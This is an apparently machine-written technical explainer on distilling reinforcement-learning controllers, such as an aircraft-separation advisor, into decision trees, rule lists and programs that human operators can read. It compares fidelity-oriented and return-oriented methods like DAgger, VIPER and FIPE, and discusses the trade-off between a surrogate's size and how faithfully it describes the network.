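# Decision trees and rules as descriptions of neural-network controllers for human operators

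## What a surrogate of a learned controller is and what an operator needs from it

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions using a rule learned through training rather than written by a person. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers. The network practises a task in a simulator while a training algorithm changes the numbers until the network does the task well. Such a network can competently fly an aircraft or advise its pilot, but the pilot could not tell from the numbers what it will do next. Engineers therefore sometimes train a much simpler model to imitate the network, and give people that model to read. This model, usually called a surrogate, may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short program. The surrogate only describes the network, which continues to fly the aircraft or advise its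 pilot.

### A controller with three actions

Keeping aircraft apart is a convenient example because the task is easy to state and the controller has few options. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, trained a network to separate simulated Boeing 747s where their routes cross or merge by changing only their speeds. Every 12 seconds, the network gives each aircraft one of three instructions: slow to the lowest allowed cruise speed, hold the current speed, or accelerate to the highest allowed cruise speed.

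Their method was reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The *state* is what the network receives at the moment of decision. Here it covers the aircraft itself and the three closest others that could still get in its way: how far each is from the end of its route, how fast it is going, how far it is from the intersection and so on, thirty numbers altogether. The *action* is the instruction, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a score that the designers attach to every step. Brittain and Wei set it at −1 whenever another aircraft came within 3 nautical miles, at a small penalty (between 0.05 and 0.085) when the closest one was 3 to 10 miles off, and at zero otherwise. Add up the rewards over an episode, which lasts until every aircraft has left the sector, and the sum is the *return*. Training looks for the policy $\pi^*$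 with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. (In practice a reward counts 1 percent less for each step it lies in the future, so a penalty five minutes ahead weighs about 78 percent as much as an immediate one.)

The reward doesn't specify any tactics, so the policy developed them in training. They worked well in 200 test runs with crossing routes, where an average of 29.99 out of 30 aircraft got through without a conflict. But these results don't show what the tactics are, and the policy itself consists of nearly 80,000 numbers, by a rough count from the published layer sizes. This is a small case. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) adds climbing,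 descending and holding altitude to the speed instructions, with a decision every 4 seconds.

### One description in three forms

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Here is a three-question tree for a controller of this kind. Its thresholds are made up for illustration; a real tree's thresholds would come from the network's behaviour.

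```
Is the nearest aircraft within 6 nautical miles?
├─ no  → HOLD
└─ yes → Is it closer than own aircraft to the next intersection?
         ├─ yes → DECELERATE
         └─ no  → Is it within 4 nautical miles?
                  ├─ yes → ACCELERATE
                  └─ no  → HOLD
```

The tree's depth is three, because its longest path has three questions, and it has four end points, or leaves. If the nearest aircraft is 5 miles away and farther from the intersection, the answers are yes, no, no, and the result is hold. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which each question compares a single input with a threshold, $x_i \le t$. The question about the intersection fits this definition if one of the inputs is the difference between two distances.

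The same content makes an if-then rule list, which a person reads from the top and leaves at the first rule that applies:

1. If the nearest aircraft is more than 6 miles away, hold.
2. Otherwise, if it is closer to the next intersection, decelerate.
3. Otherwise, if it is within 4 miles, accelerate.
4. Otherwise, hold.

As a program, with `gap` for the distance to the nearest aircraft and `lead` for how many miles closer it is to the intersection, it is a little shorter, because "hold" appears only once:

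```
def advise(gap, lead):
    if gap <= 6 and lead > 0:
        return "decelerate"
    if gap <= 4:
        return "accelerate"
    return "hold"
```

Engineers obtain a real surrogate by *distillation*. They run the network, record each state together with the action the network chose in it, and fit the simple model to those records. Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation*, did this for two speed-advisory networks from the same line of research, and then counted how often tree and network picked the same action. That share is the *fidelity*:

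$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T(s) = N(s)\,\right]$$

$S$ is a stated set of states, $T(s)$ is the surrogate's action, $N(s)$ is the network's, and the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The states without a match make up the *disagreement region*. Random choice among three actions would score about 33 percent. Suppose a tree has a fidelity of 95 percent and an aircraft gets 100 instructions during twenty minutes in the sector. If the flight resembles the states in $S$, someone reading the tree should expect about five of those instructions to differ from the tree's actions. The fidelity score does not identify which ones.

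Guo and colleagues found an example of how such surprises arise. They looked at pairs of aircraft on different routes heading for the same intersection. In three of four pairs, the network's choices followed a simple rule: the aircraft closer to the intersection accelerated, and the other held its speed or slowed down. In the fourth pair both accelerated, which Guo and colleagues attributed to two other aircraft that the trailing one had to stay ahead of. The made-up tree above uses information about only the nearest aircraft, so if the pair were within 6 miles of each other, it would give "decelerate" for an aircraft that the network accelerated.

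### Agreement, performance and ease of reading

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the usual definitions. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules and the network agree. Accuracy is the share that the rules get right. Consistency means that repeated extractions yield rules that give the same answers. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The tree above is equivalent to four rules with at most three conditions each.

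A tree's accuracy at the task is easy to confuse with its fidelity to the network, because a close copy of a good network will usually be good at the task too. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted trees of no more than 15 questions from networks that classified medical, genetic and political data. On heart-disease records, the tree was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than its network and disagreed with it on 5.9 percent of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the loss of accuracy was almost the same, at 3.0 points, but the tree disagreed with its network on 14.3 percent of cases. Judged by loss of accuracy alone, the two trees would have seemed about equally good as descriptions of their networks.

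Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy inevitably conflict whenever the network makes mistakes, because rules that copy a mistake lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou would choose between the two according to what the rules are for. Someone who wants good, readable rules and has no further use for the network should ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy, and should even regret rules that do better than the network, since they hide its errors. Putting fidelity first seems clearly right for an operator. If the network wrongly accelerates in some state and the surrogate sensibly gives "decelerate", the operator is misled about what the network does when a correct description matters most.

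Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, points out that controllers are harder to assess because no answer key lists the correct action in each state. Performance therefore has to mean return, and very different policies can earn the same return. Suppose two aircraft are converging on an intersection. The network slows one and lets the other pass, while the surrogate would have sent the slowed aircraft through first. Both choices avoid a conflict and could earn identical returns, but an operator who trusted the surrogate would have expected the opposite manoeuvre. Close agreement with the network does not guarantee good performance either. Bewley cites a driving experiment in which medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest matched the original policies on more than 99.9 percent of test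 states. Bewley advises treating a surrogate as a "scientific instrument" for examining the network and never judging it by how well it drives.

Even without performance, the three remaining criteria conflict. Craven and Shavlik capped the size of their trees while acknowledging that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network faithfully. Consistency probably deserves more attention than it gets. Zhou's definition requires only that the answers stay the same. Bastani and colleagues used a stricter measure. They extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same question in the same position. The figure was 67 percent for their own method and 25 percent for an older one. A pilot who had memorised a tree would have to relearn it if the next extraction used different questions, even if the answers hardly changed.

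### What an operator wants to know

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two audiences in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which offers guidance to companies seeking approval for such systems. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want to trace how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits and the regions where it performs poorly, and detect bias in the data. Flight crews and air traffic controllers need grounds for trusting the system, some understanding of its decisions, and help in anticipating its behaviour.

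A surrogate could be most useful for helping operators anticipate what a controller will do. In systems that EASA places at Level 2, software may select and carry out actions that the human can override, but a pilot can override them in time only by knowing what is coming. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. On-screen explanations cannot always help either, because according to the concept paper, real-time explanations have no benefit when a situation is time-critical. The concept paper uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system in training and later use to interpret its actions. A decision tree small enough to remember is an obvious candidate for that kind of knowledge.

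Developers, by contrast, need to know the reasons for a model's outputs. Bastani and colleagues intended their trees for data scientists diagnosing faults in the underlying model. Their test subjects were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, who had a minute or two for each question. They also argue that a tree that approximates the model closely enough mirrors its computation. Fidelity alone does not support that claim, because two functions can compute the same outputs in different ways. A certifier should worry about this difference, but an operator mostly need not. If a tree gives the controller's action for the wrong reason, a pilot can still use it to predict what the aircraft is about to do, as long as the tree remains correct in the states the pilot meets.

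Guo and colleagues make a similar division. They give pilots and air traffic controllers the tree in real time, and give certification agencies a separate analysis of how strongly each input affects the network. But their tree is better suited to explaining an instruction than to forecasting one. Each node uses a weighted combination of all the inputs, and the simplified display shows only the input with the largest weight at each node. In their worked example, the display lists the aircraft's distance to its destination, another aircraft's distance to its own destination, and the gap to the closest aircraft, followed by the instruction to decelerate. A reader learns which inputs mattered but gets no thresholds for working out the next instruction. Guo and colleagues evaluated it in simulation, without pilots or air traffic controllers, so it is unknown whether it would help anyone anticipate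 the network.

EASA asks applicants to ensure the "validity" of the explanations they provide, which for a surrogate almost certainly means agreement with the network. The objective is one sentence long, and EASA suggests no way to meet it, although it does suggest ways to meet the objectives for clarity, relevance and timing. The second issue of EASA's guidance also leaves reinforcement learning, the technique behind all the aircraft controllers described here, for later. EASA has since proposed a third issue that covers it.

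### When the tree is itself the controller

A tree can also be the controller itself rather than a description of one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 34 that build a readable surrogate of an opaque policy, half of them using trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly, ten of them using trees. The two kinds of tree may look identical, and both may be distilled from a network, since engineers can then discard the network and use the tree to control the aircraft.

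Suppose a tree's output is "hold". If the tree is the controller, then "hold" is the instruction, and a person who expected something else has misread the tree. But a person can read a surrogate tree correctly and still be wrong about what the controller will do, because the network may output a different action.

The central question about a surrogate is whether a person who relies on it makes mistakes where it departs from the network. They might not. An experienced air traffic controller, shown the fourth pair of aircraft in Guo and colleagues' example, might notice the other traffic and expect the acceleration whatever the tree predicts. A novice might trust the tree and make the same error. A few surprises might also lead people to stop using the tree altogether, even in the many states where it is right. Fidelity scores cannot answer this question because they are computed without human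 participants. That requires a forward-prediction test, in which people see a state from the disagreement region and say what the network will do next, and a comparison with people who never saw the tree.

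## Training a decision tree to imitate the network

Engineers who distill a network into a decision tree must choose which states to record and, if the tree is too small to avoid every mistake, which mistakes matter most. In the best-known methods, both choices are suited to a tree that will replace the network. A tree that only describes the network needs different choices, but people who build such trees often use the same methods.

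### From rollouts to a tree

The training data comes from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the network, usually in a simulator. Each step of a rollout becomes one row of a table, with the numbers that make up the state followed by the action the network took. That action is the row's label, even if it was a bad one. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses 100,000 rows from 1,000 episodes, with 50 numbers per state, and another 20,000 rows for checking the fit.

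Some networks output a probability for each action and then draw one at random. Engineers can record either the most likely action or the one drawn. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a single decision tree and a forest of 100 trees to imitate a controller that switches connections in a simulated electricity grid. They recorded three draws for every state, so the same state could appear with conflicting actions. They suspect this is why the forest copied the network less well than the single tree did. If the network will always take its most likely action in service, a tree meant for operators should be trained on that action.

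The standard way to fit the tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the rows in one group and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions. It usually measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the group's rows that have action $a$. The impurity is zero if all the rows have the same action.

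Suppose the table has 100 rows from a speed-advisory network: 60 "hold", 25 "decelerate" and 15 "accelerate". The impurity is $1 - (0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2) = 0.555$. The question "Is the nearest aircraft within 6 nautical miles?" might put 50 "hold" rows on the "no" side, for an impurity of 0. The other 50 rows would be 10 "hold", 25 "decelerate" and 15 "accelerate", for an impurity of 0.62. The average over both sides is 0.31, a drop of 0.245. A question about the aircraft's own speed might leave two groups almost as mixed as the original and reduce the impurity by less than 0.01. CART tries every input and every useful threshold, keeps the question with the largest drop, and repeats the search inside each branch. It never revises an earlier question, so the result may not be the best tree of its size.

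Engineers usually limit the tree's growth by capping its depth or number of leaves. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its rows. If a leaf has 45 rows with "decelerate" and 5 with "hold", it outputs "decelerate", and those 5 states belong to the disagreement region. A small tree has many mixed leaves like this.

Deep in the tree, CART may have only a few rows left to choose a question from. More rollouts help, but a more direct remedy is to generate new states for the branch that needs them, since the network can label any state. In their 2017 work on model extraction, Bastani and colleagues estimated how the inputs were distributed, generated new states inside the branch, and ran the original model on each one. For a controller that has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, this raised fidelity from 78.6 percent with ordinary CART to 81.3 percent. However, some generated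 states may combine values that never occur together, such as a certain position and speed.

### Why the copy fails when it takes over

Behaviour cloning trains an imitator once, on the original's own rollouts. A tree made this way can match the network on 99.9 percent of the recorded states and still control aircraft badly. Sooner or later it outputs "hold" where the network would have slowed the aircraft down. The gap to the next aircraft is then smaller than any in the records, because the network always kept larger gaps. With no recorded example of this situation, the tree's next output is close to arbitrary, and another wrong output moves the aircraft even further from the recorded states.

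Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert meets can make up to $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average in a run of $H$ steps. One error can lead to states the expert does not meet, where the imitator may err at every remaining step. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

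Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), puts the imitator's own blunders into the training data. Applied to a tree and a network, its simplest version works like this:

1. Run the network, record the states and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states that it leads to.
3. Compute the network's action in each of those states, and add these rows to the table.
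4. Fit a new tree to the whole table, and return to step 2.

In each round, engineers record the states the tree reaches, discard its actions, and add the states to the training table with the network's action for each. The table therefore comes to include situations that arise from the tree's mistakes. The network can label thousands of states in moments, which would be tedious for a human expert. After a fixed number of rounds, engineers keep the tree that does best in validation.

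DAgger reduces the worst case to roughly $uH\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states collected during training and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, $u$ is small and errors no longer compound. The method also seems to work in practice. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. DAgger produced clearly higher returns than behaviour cloning on simple control problems and on simulated robots.

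### Which states a description should cover

When a tree only describes the network, its errors cannot compound in this way, because the network stays in control and its action, not the tree's prediction, determines the next state. If the tree is wrong in 0.1 percent of the states that the network meets, someone who uses it to predict 100 instructions should expect 0.1 wrong predictions, and this expected number cannot rise to 10 even in the worst case.

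So the main reason for running the tree disappears, and the choice of training states depends on what the operator will see. Bewley distinguishes fidelity on the states the network meets, on the states the tree would meet if it were in control, and on states someone has selected as interesting. Bewley considers the network's states the obvious default for interpreting a network, whereas DAgger favours the tree's states.

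The extra rows also have a drawback. A small tree has only a few splits, and CART will use some of them on situations that the network never gets into. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, warn that such states can change the tree's structure and make it less consistent with the network. Even so, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used DAgger for a tree whose only purpose was to explain an agent. They had a language model put the tree's path for a given state into words. They used DAgger to overcome the accumulation of errors, which is not a problem for a tree that never acts.

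Ordinary rollouts probably cover too few states. A pilot who thinks a minute ahead applies the tree several times, predicting, for example, that the network will slow the aircraft now, that the gap will then be 7 miles, and that the network will then hold. After the first step, the pilot is reasoning about states that follow from the tree's own predictions, so errors can compound much as they would if the tree were in control. The effect should be small over two or three steps. Overrides matter more, because a pilot who overrides the network and then hands control back may leave the aircraft in a state that the network would never have reached alone.

 

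Engineers could cover such states by adding simulated overrides to the rollouts and recording what the network does afterwards. Running the tree might not produce these states, because its mistakes may not resemble a pilot's interventions.

### VIPER and the weight of a state

Plain DAgger treats every mismatch as equally bad. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which weights some mismatches more heavily than others and is probably the best-known method for turning a network controller into a tree. They wanted a tree that could replace the network and was small enough for software to prove properties of it.

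VIPER uses the network's estimates of future return. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards. $V(s)$ is the return from following the network straight away. A wrong action therefore costs $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, and VIPER weights each state by the cost of the worst one:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Each round begins as in DAgger. Engineers run the network in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds, label the visited states with the network's actions, and add them to the table. They then sample rows from the table with probability proportional to $w(s)$ and fit a tree to the sample with ordinary CART. After the last round, they keep the best tree from all the rounds. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 rollouts. For networks that output only action probabilities, the logarithm of the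 probability replaces $Q$.

In an example with invented values, the three actions in state A are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8, so its weight is $10 - 9.8 = 0.2$. In state B they are worth 10, 4 and −50, so its weight is $10 - (-50) = 60$, and it counts 300 times as much as state A.

Suppose the tree has reached its size limit, and one leaf contains 200 states like A, where the network holds speed, and one state like B, where it decelerates. By a plain count, the leaf's action is "hold", which is right for 200 of the 201 states. By weight, "hold" gets $200 \times 0.2 = 40$ and "decelerate" gets 60, so the action becomes "decelerate". This is a good choice for a tree in control, since it gives up at most 40 in total return to avoid a possible loss of 60. But an operator reading that leaf would be wrong about the network in 200 of the 201 states. Real leaves will rarely be so lopsided, but a VIPER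 tree can generally perform well and still show a different action from the network's wherever the choice matters little.

A proof in the VIPER paper shows how much the goal of earning reward can differ from the goal of predicting the network. In its example, a corridor has a large prize through a door near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The network goes left and takes the door. A policy of always going left misses the door and earns nothing, while a policy of always going right earns almost the full prize. Bastani and colleagues use this to show that counting mismatches with the network picks the worse controller. However, always going left is the better policy for predicting the network, because it gets only one move wrong, while always going right gets every move wrong.

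The weighting is also supposed to make trees smaller. In the 2018 experiments, a tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score at Pong with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) did not find this advantage on the original Atari version of Pong, where trees of equal size did about equally well with either method. They suggest this may be because their networks lacked good $Q$ estimates, their trees used questions that compare two inputs, or they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

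### Training for return or for fidelity

A tree that copied the network everywhere would be perfect by both standards. The standards conflict because a readable tree can't copy the network everywhere, so its training has to determine where the two will differ.

Bewley argues that researchers should decide whether they are building a new agent or interpreting an existing one, and criticises the VIPER paper for analysing a tree to prove things about the network. That seems unfair, since the proofs are about the trees themselves. But anyone who reads such a tree as a description of the network does risk mistaking the tree's properties for the network's. In a simplified Pong, a network and its 31-node tree both scored perfectly in testing, but verification software found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball. The network did not have this flaw.

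Li and colleagues optimised more directly for return than VIPER does. VIPER penalises every wrong action in a state equally, whereas their method penalises each action by $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ when choosing the tree's questions. This worked poorly for small trees. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 200, trees limited to 3 nodes averaged 17.8. Adding a fixed penalty for each mismatch with the network raised the average to 175.7, the same as behaviour cloning. Putting some weight on fidelity can therefore improve return too, though Li and colleagues chose the penalty size that gave the best return.

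Their Pong results are more relevant to trees used as descriptions. When they restricted VIPER to the network's own rollouts, its tree scored −7.6, against 21.0 for standard VIPER. Yet they rated this tree as faithful to the network as their own method's tree, and more faithful than standard VIPER's. It may therefore be the better description, even though it plays badly. The evidence is only suggestive, because they compared distributions of states and did not count how often the tree and the network chose the same action.

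Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, made fidelity part of the objective. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return that grows with the squared difference between the tree's and the network's action probabilities. They tested it on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II:

| Method | Agreement, 3 units a side | Win rate, 3 units a side | Agreement, 8 units a side | Win rate, 8 units a side |
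|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |

In the smaller battles, VIPER won as often as DAgger but agreed less with the network, as expected from its weighting. FIPE improved agreement substantially in these battles but only slightly in the bigger ones. The penalty may not explain all of this improvement, because FIPE also keeps and ranks up to ten candidate trees during training. FIPE also still rewards return, which is irrelevant when the tree is meant to describe the network.

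Papers from 2025 and 2026 pursue different objectives. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) replaced a network that adjusts a wind farm's output with a readable sum of simple curves instead of a tree. They gave more weight to training examples in which the network had earned more than a simple price rule. This cut average costs from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt in each 15-minute period, while the overall fit to the network stayed the same. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) also prioritizes success at the task and only monitors agreement with the network. Those priorities are sensible when the copy will replace the network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025), however, uses VIPER to explain a network that recommends pit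 stops, even though VIPER weights training examples to improve return. Its trees reached 97 percent agreement at best, so the method can produce a close copy when the task allows it.

Operators need the tree to match the network's action even where another action would have been just as good. Plain CART on the network's labels already comes close to training for this, provided that the rollouts cover the situations operators will face. Rare emergencies need extra rows, or the tree will group them with routine states. Dmitruka and Freivalds instead recorded only states in which at least one power line was above 85 percent of its limit. Their tree earned more reward than the network, but its training gives no reason to trust it to predict the network when no line is above that level.

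It is reasonable to weight some states more heavily, since a wrong prediction in an emergency can do more harm than one in cruise, but VIPER's weights are a poor guide to that harm. Suppose an aircraft can only slow down or speed up, and the network's values for these actions are 10 and 9.9. VIPER gives this state little weight because the values are so close. But an air traffic controller who expects the aircraft to slow down might clear another one through the gap ahead of it, and the network's values don't reflect that risk if the simulator doesn't include an air traffic controller. Better weights would depend on what an operator might do after a wrong prediction, and none of these methods uses such weights.

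## Choosing the form and size of the description

A tree that is too small can disagree with its network even when its training data is ideal. This happens whenever the network's choice depends on several inputs in combination, because an ordinary tree tests one input at a time. Engineers can grow the tree until the disagreement is tolerable or switch to a form that expresses the combination directly, such as a weighted sum or a short program, but both options make the description harder to read.

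### Why small trees lose fidelity

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that each range from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. It advises decelerating when $x + y < 1$ and holding speed otherwise. On a square plot of the inputs, the advice changes along a diagonal line. Each question in an ordinary tree splits the plot along a vertical or horizontal line, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

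Let the tree cut $x$ into $n$ columns of width $1/n$ and use one threshold for $y$ in each column. The diagonal drops by $1/n$ from one side of a column to the other, and the best threshold is halfway down. Tree and network then disagree in two small triangles per column, each $1/(2n)$ wide and $1/(2n)$ high. Over all the columns, the disagreement region covers

$$n \times 2 \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4n}$$

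of the square. Each column takes two leaves. With 4 columns and 8 leaves, the tree disagrees with the network on 6.25 percent of the square, and with 8 columns and 16 leaves on 3.1 percent. Halving the error always takes twice as many leaves, so getting down to 1 percent takes 50.

A third input makes the tree much larger. Suppose the network decelerates when $x + y + z < 1.5$. If the tree divides both $x$ and $y$ into eight parts and uses thresholds for $z$, it again differs from the network on 3.1 percent of states, but it needs 96 leaves instead of 16. Brittain and Wei's aircraft-separation network has thirty inputs, though its output probably doesn't depend on all of them at once.

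The errors all lie along the line where the advice changes. If $y$ stands for a gap of 0 to 16 nautical miles, the 16-leaf tree never misplaces the change by more than one mile. An operator who relied on it would expect the right manoeuvre slightly too early or too late. These errors still matter, because the 97 percent of correct predictions include all the states far from the line, where the advice is not about to change and an operator hardly needs a prediction.

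### Six forms and the work of reading them

| Form | What it expresses compactly | What a reader must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one input per question | Fixed limits on single quantities | One comparison per level |
| Tree with weighted sums | Trade-offs between inputs, such as $x + y < 1$ | A multiplication for each input, and a sum, at every level |
| Soft decision tree | Gradual shifts from one action to another | A weighted sum and a probability at every node, then a mixture of all the leaves |
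| Tree with formulas in the leaves | Actions that are amounts, such as thrust | One comparison per level, then a formula |
| Rule list | A default with a few exceptions | Each condition in turn until one holds |
| Program | Memory, arithmetic and repeated steps | Whatever the code computes, sometimes from past readings |

A single weighted sum can replace the whole staircase with no loss of fidelity. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give an extreme example for the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their policy, which they trained directly instead of copying it from a network, has only one question and gets the maximum score. It pushes the cart left if

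$$-0.16 - 0.31p - 2.1v - 6.6a - 2.3w > 0$$

and right otherwise. Here $p$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, $a$ is the pole's angle, $w$ is how fast the angle is changing, and positive values mean rightward.

Suppose the cart is at 0.5 and moving at 0.2, while the pole leans left at −0.05 and is tipping further at −0.1. The angle has by far the largest weight, and a left-leaning pole favours a push to the left. But the whole sum is −0.175, so the policy pushes right. A reader has to do all the arithmetic to see this. Guo and colleagues' simplified display for aircraft separation names only the most heavily weighted input at each node, so it could easily mislead someone in the same way.

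Some weighted sums are easier to read. Kohler and colleagues (2024) used questions that compare two meaningful inputs, and a person can often tell at a glance which of two distances is shorter. But slanted cuts are generally harder to read than simple thresholds, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) point out in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*.

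A soft decision tree also uses weighted sums, but it turns each one into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}^{T}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the node's weights and offset, and $\sigma$ is typically an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A large $\beta$ makes the choice nearly all-or-nothing. With $\beta = 10$ and the sum $x + y - 1$, a state just past the diagonal, at $x + y = 1.1$, goes right with probability 0.73. Each leaf holds its own set of action probabilities, and the tree's output mixes all the leaves according to how likely the state is to reach them. Even at depth three, that means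 seven weighted sums and eight leaves for a single prediction. This can capture a network whose preferences shift gradually, but it is a poor trade for an operator who only wants to know which of three instructions comes next.

Formulas in the leaves are useful when the action is an amount. An ordinary leaf can output only one amount, so the tree needs a staircase to imitate a smooth increase. Deproost and colleagues apply the same idea without a tree. They place reference points among the possible states and attach a linear formula to each one, and the formula of the nearest point gives the action. This divides the states into regions called Voronoi cells. For an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley, one run produced only three cells. In the middle cell, the force on the car is

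$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is its position and $v$ its velocity. At $x = -0.5$, a stationary car gets a force of −0.64, which pushes it left. If it is already moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.55, which speeds it up. A reader could reasonably summarise this cell as "push the way the car is going, and left if it has stopped". Such summaries are much harder for the two-legged robot in the same paper, because finding the nearest reference point there involves 24 inputs.

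A tree can express anything a rule list can, but the two are read differently. A full tree of depth three has seven questions. Written as eight independent rules, it has 24 conditions, because every rule repeats the path to its leaf. An ordered list avoids this repetition, but each rule applies only where all the earlier ones did not. A pilot who looked up only the twelfth rule might think it covers every aircraft within 4 miles, when the first eleven rules already cover most of them.

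An action in a list can also be a procedure that the reader already knows. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), a program for factory scheduling uses two weighted sums to choose among three standard dispatching rules, such as doing the shortest job first. A factory planner needs no explanation of that rule. The same approach might suit aviation, where a leaf could name a standard procedure instead of a single speed change.

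### Extracting a program from a network

A program can use past readings and arithmetic that only an enormous tree could imitate. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) developed a method for extracting such a program from a network and tested it on a simulated racing car. The controller took input from 29 sensors and set the steering and acceleration.

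There are far too many possible programs to search blindly, so a person first writes a template, which Verma and colleagues call a sketch. Their template for the car allows if-then-else statements whose conditions are weighted sums of sensor readings. Each branch ends in a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering formula for keeping a reading near a target:

$$\text{output} = c_1 \times \text{current error} + c_2 \times \text{sum of recent errors} + c_3 \times \text{latest change}$$

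The error is the target minus the reading, and the change is the previous reading minus the latest one. The template leaves open how many branches there are, which sensors they use, and all the constants. The search fills these in as follows:

1. Train a network, drive one lap with it, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List programs that fit the template, adjust the constants in each so that it imitates the recorded actions, and try the closest imitations on the track. Start with the one that earns the most reward.
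3. Drive a lap with the current program, compute what the network would have done at each moment, and add these examples to the records.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and adjust their constants too. Choose the program whose outputs are closest to the network's.
5. Drive a lap with the new program. If it earns more reward than the previous one, go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop and keep the previous one.

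In steps 2 and 4, closeness means a small total distance

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

where $H$ is the set of recorded sensor histories, $e(h)$ is the program's output for a history and $e_N(h)$ is the network's. The network is a useful guide because it supplies a target for every moment of the lap. Reward is a total for the whole lap, and a small edit to the program can change it erratically. Without the network's guidance, the search found a program that took 2 minutes 7 seconds on the easier of two tracks, against 1 minute 2 seconds with it. On the harder track it found nothing in twelve hours that could finish. Removing the template, or the extra examples from step 3, left the search with no program that could complete a lap on either track.

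The resulting program for acceleration uses two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine-speed reading to 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise. These targets are easy to understand, but they aren't enough to predict the output, which can depend more on the latest change in the reading than on its distance from the target. For example, if the target is 0.44 and the reading has just fallen from 0.43 to 0.42, the current error contributes 0.08 to the output ($3.97 \times 0.02$), while the latest change contributes 0.49 ($48.79 \times 0.01$).

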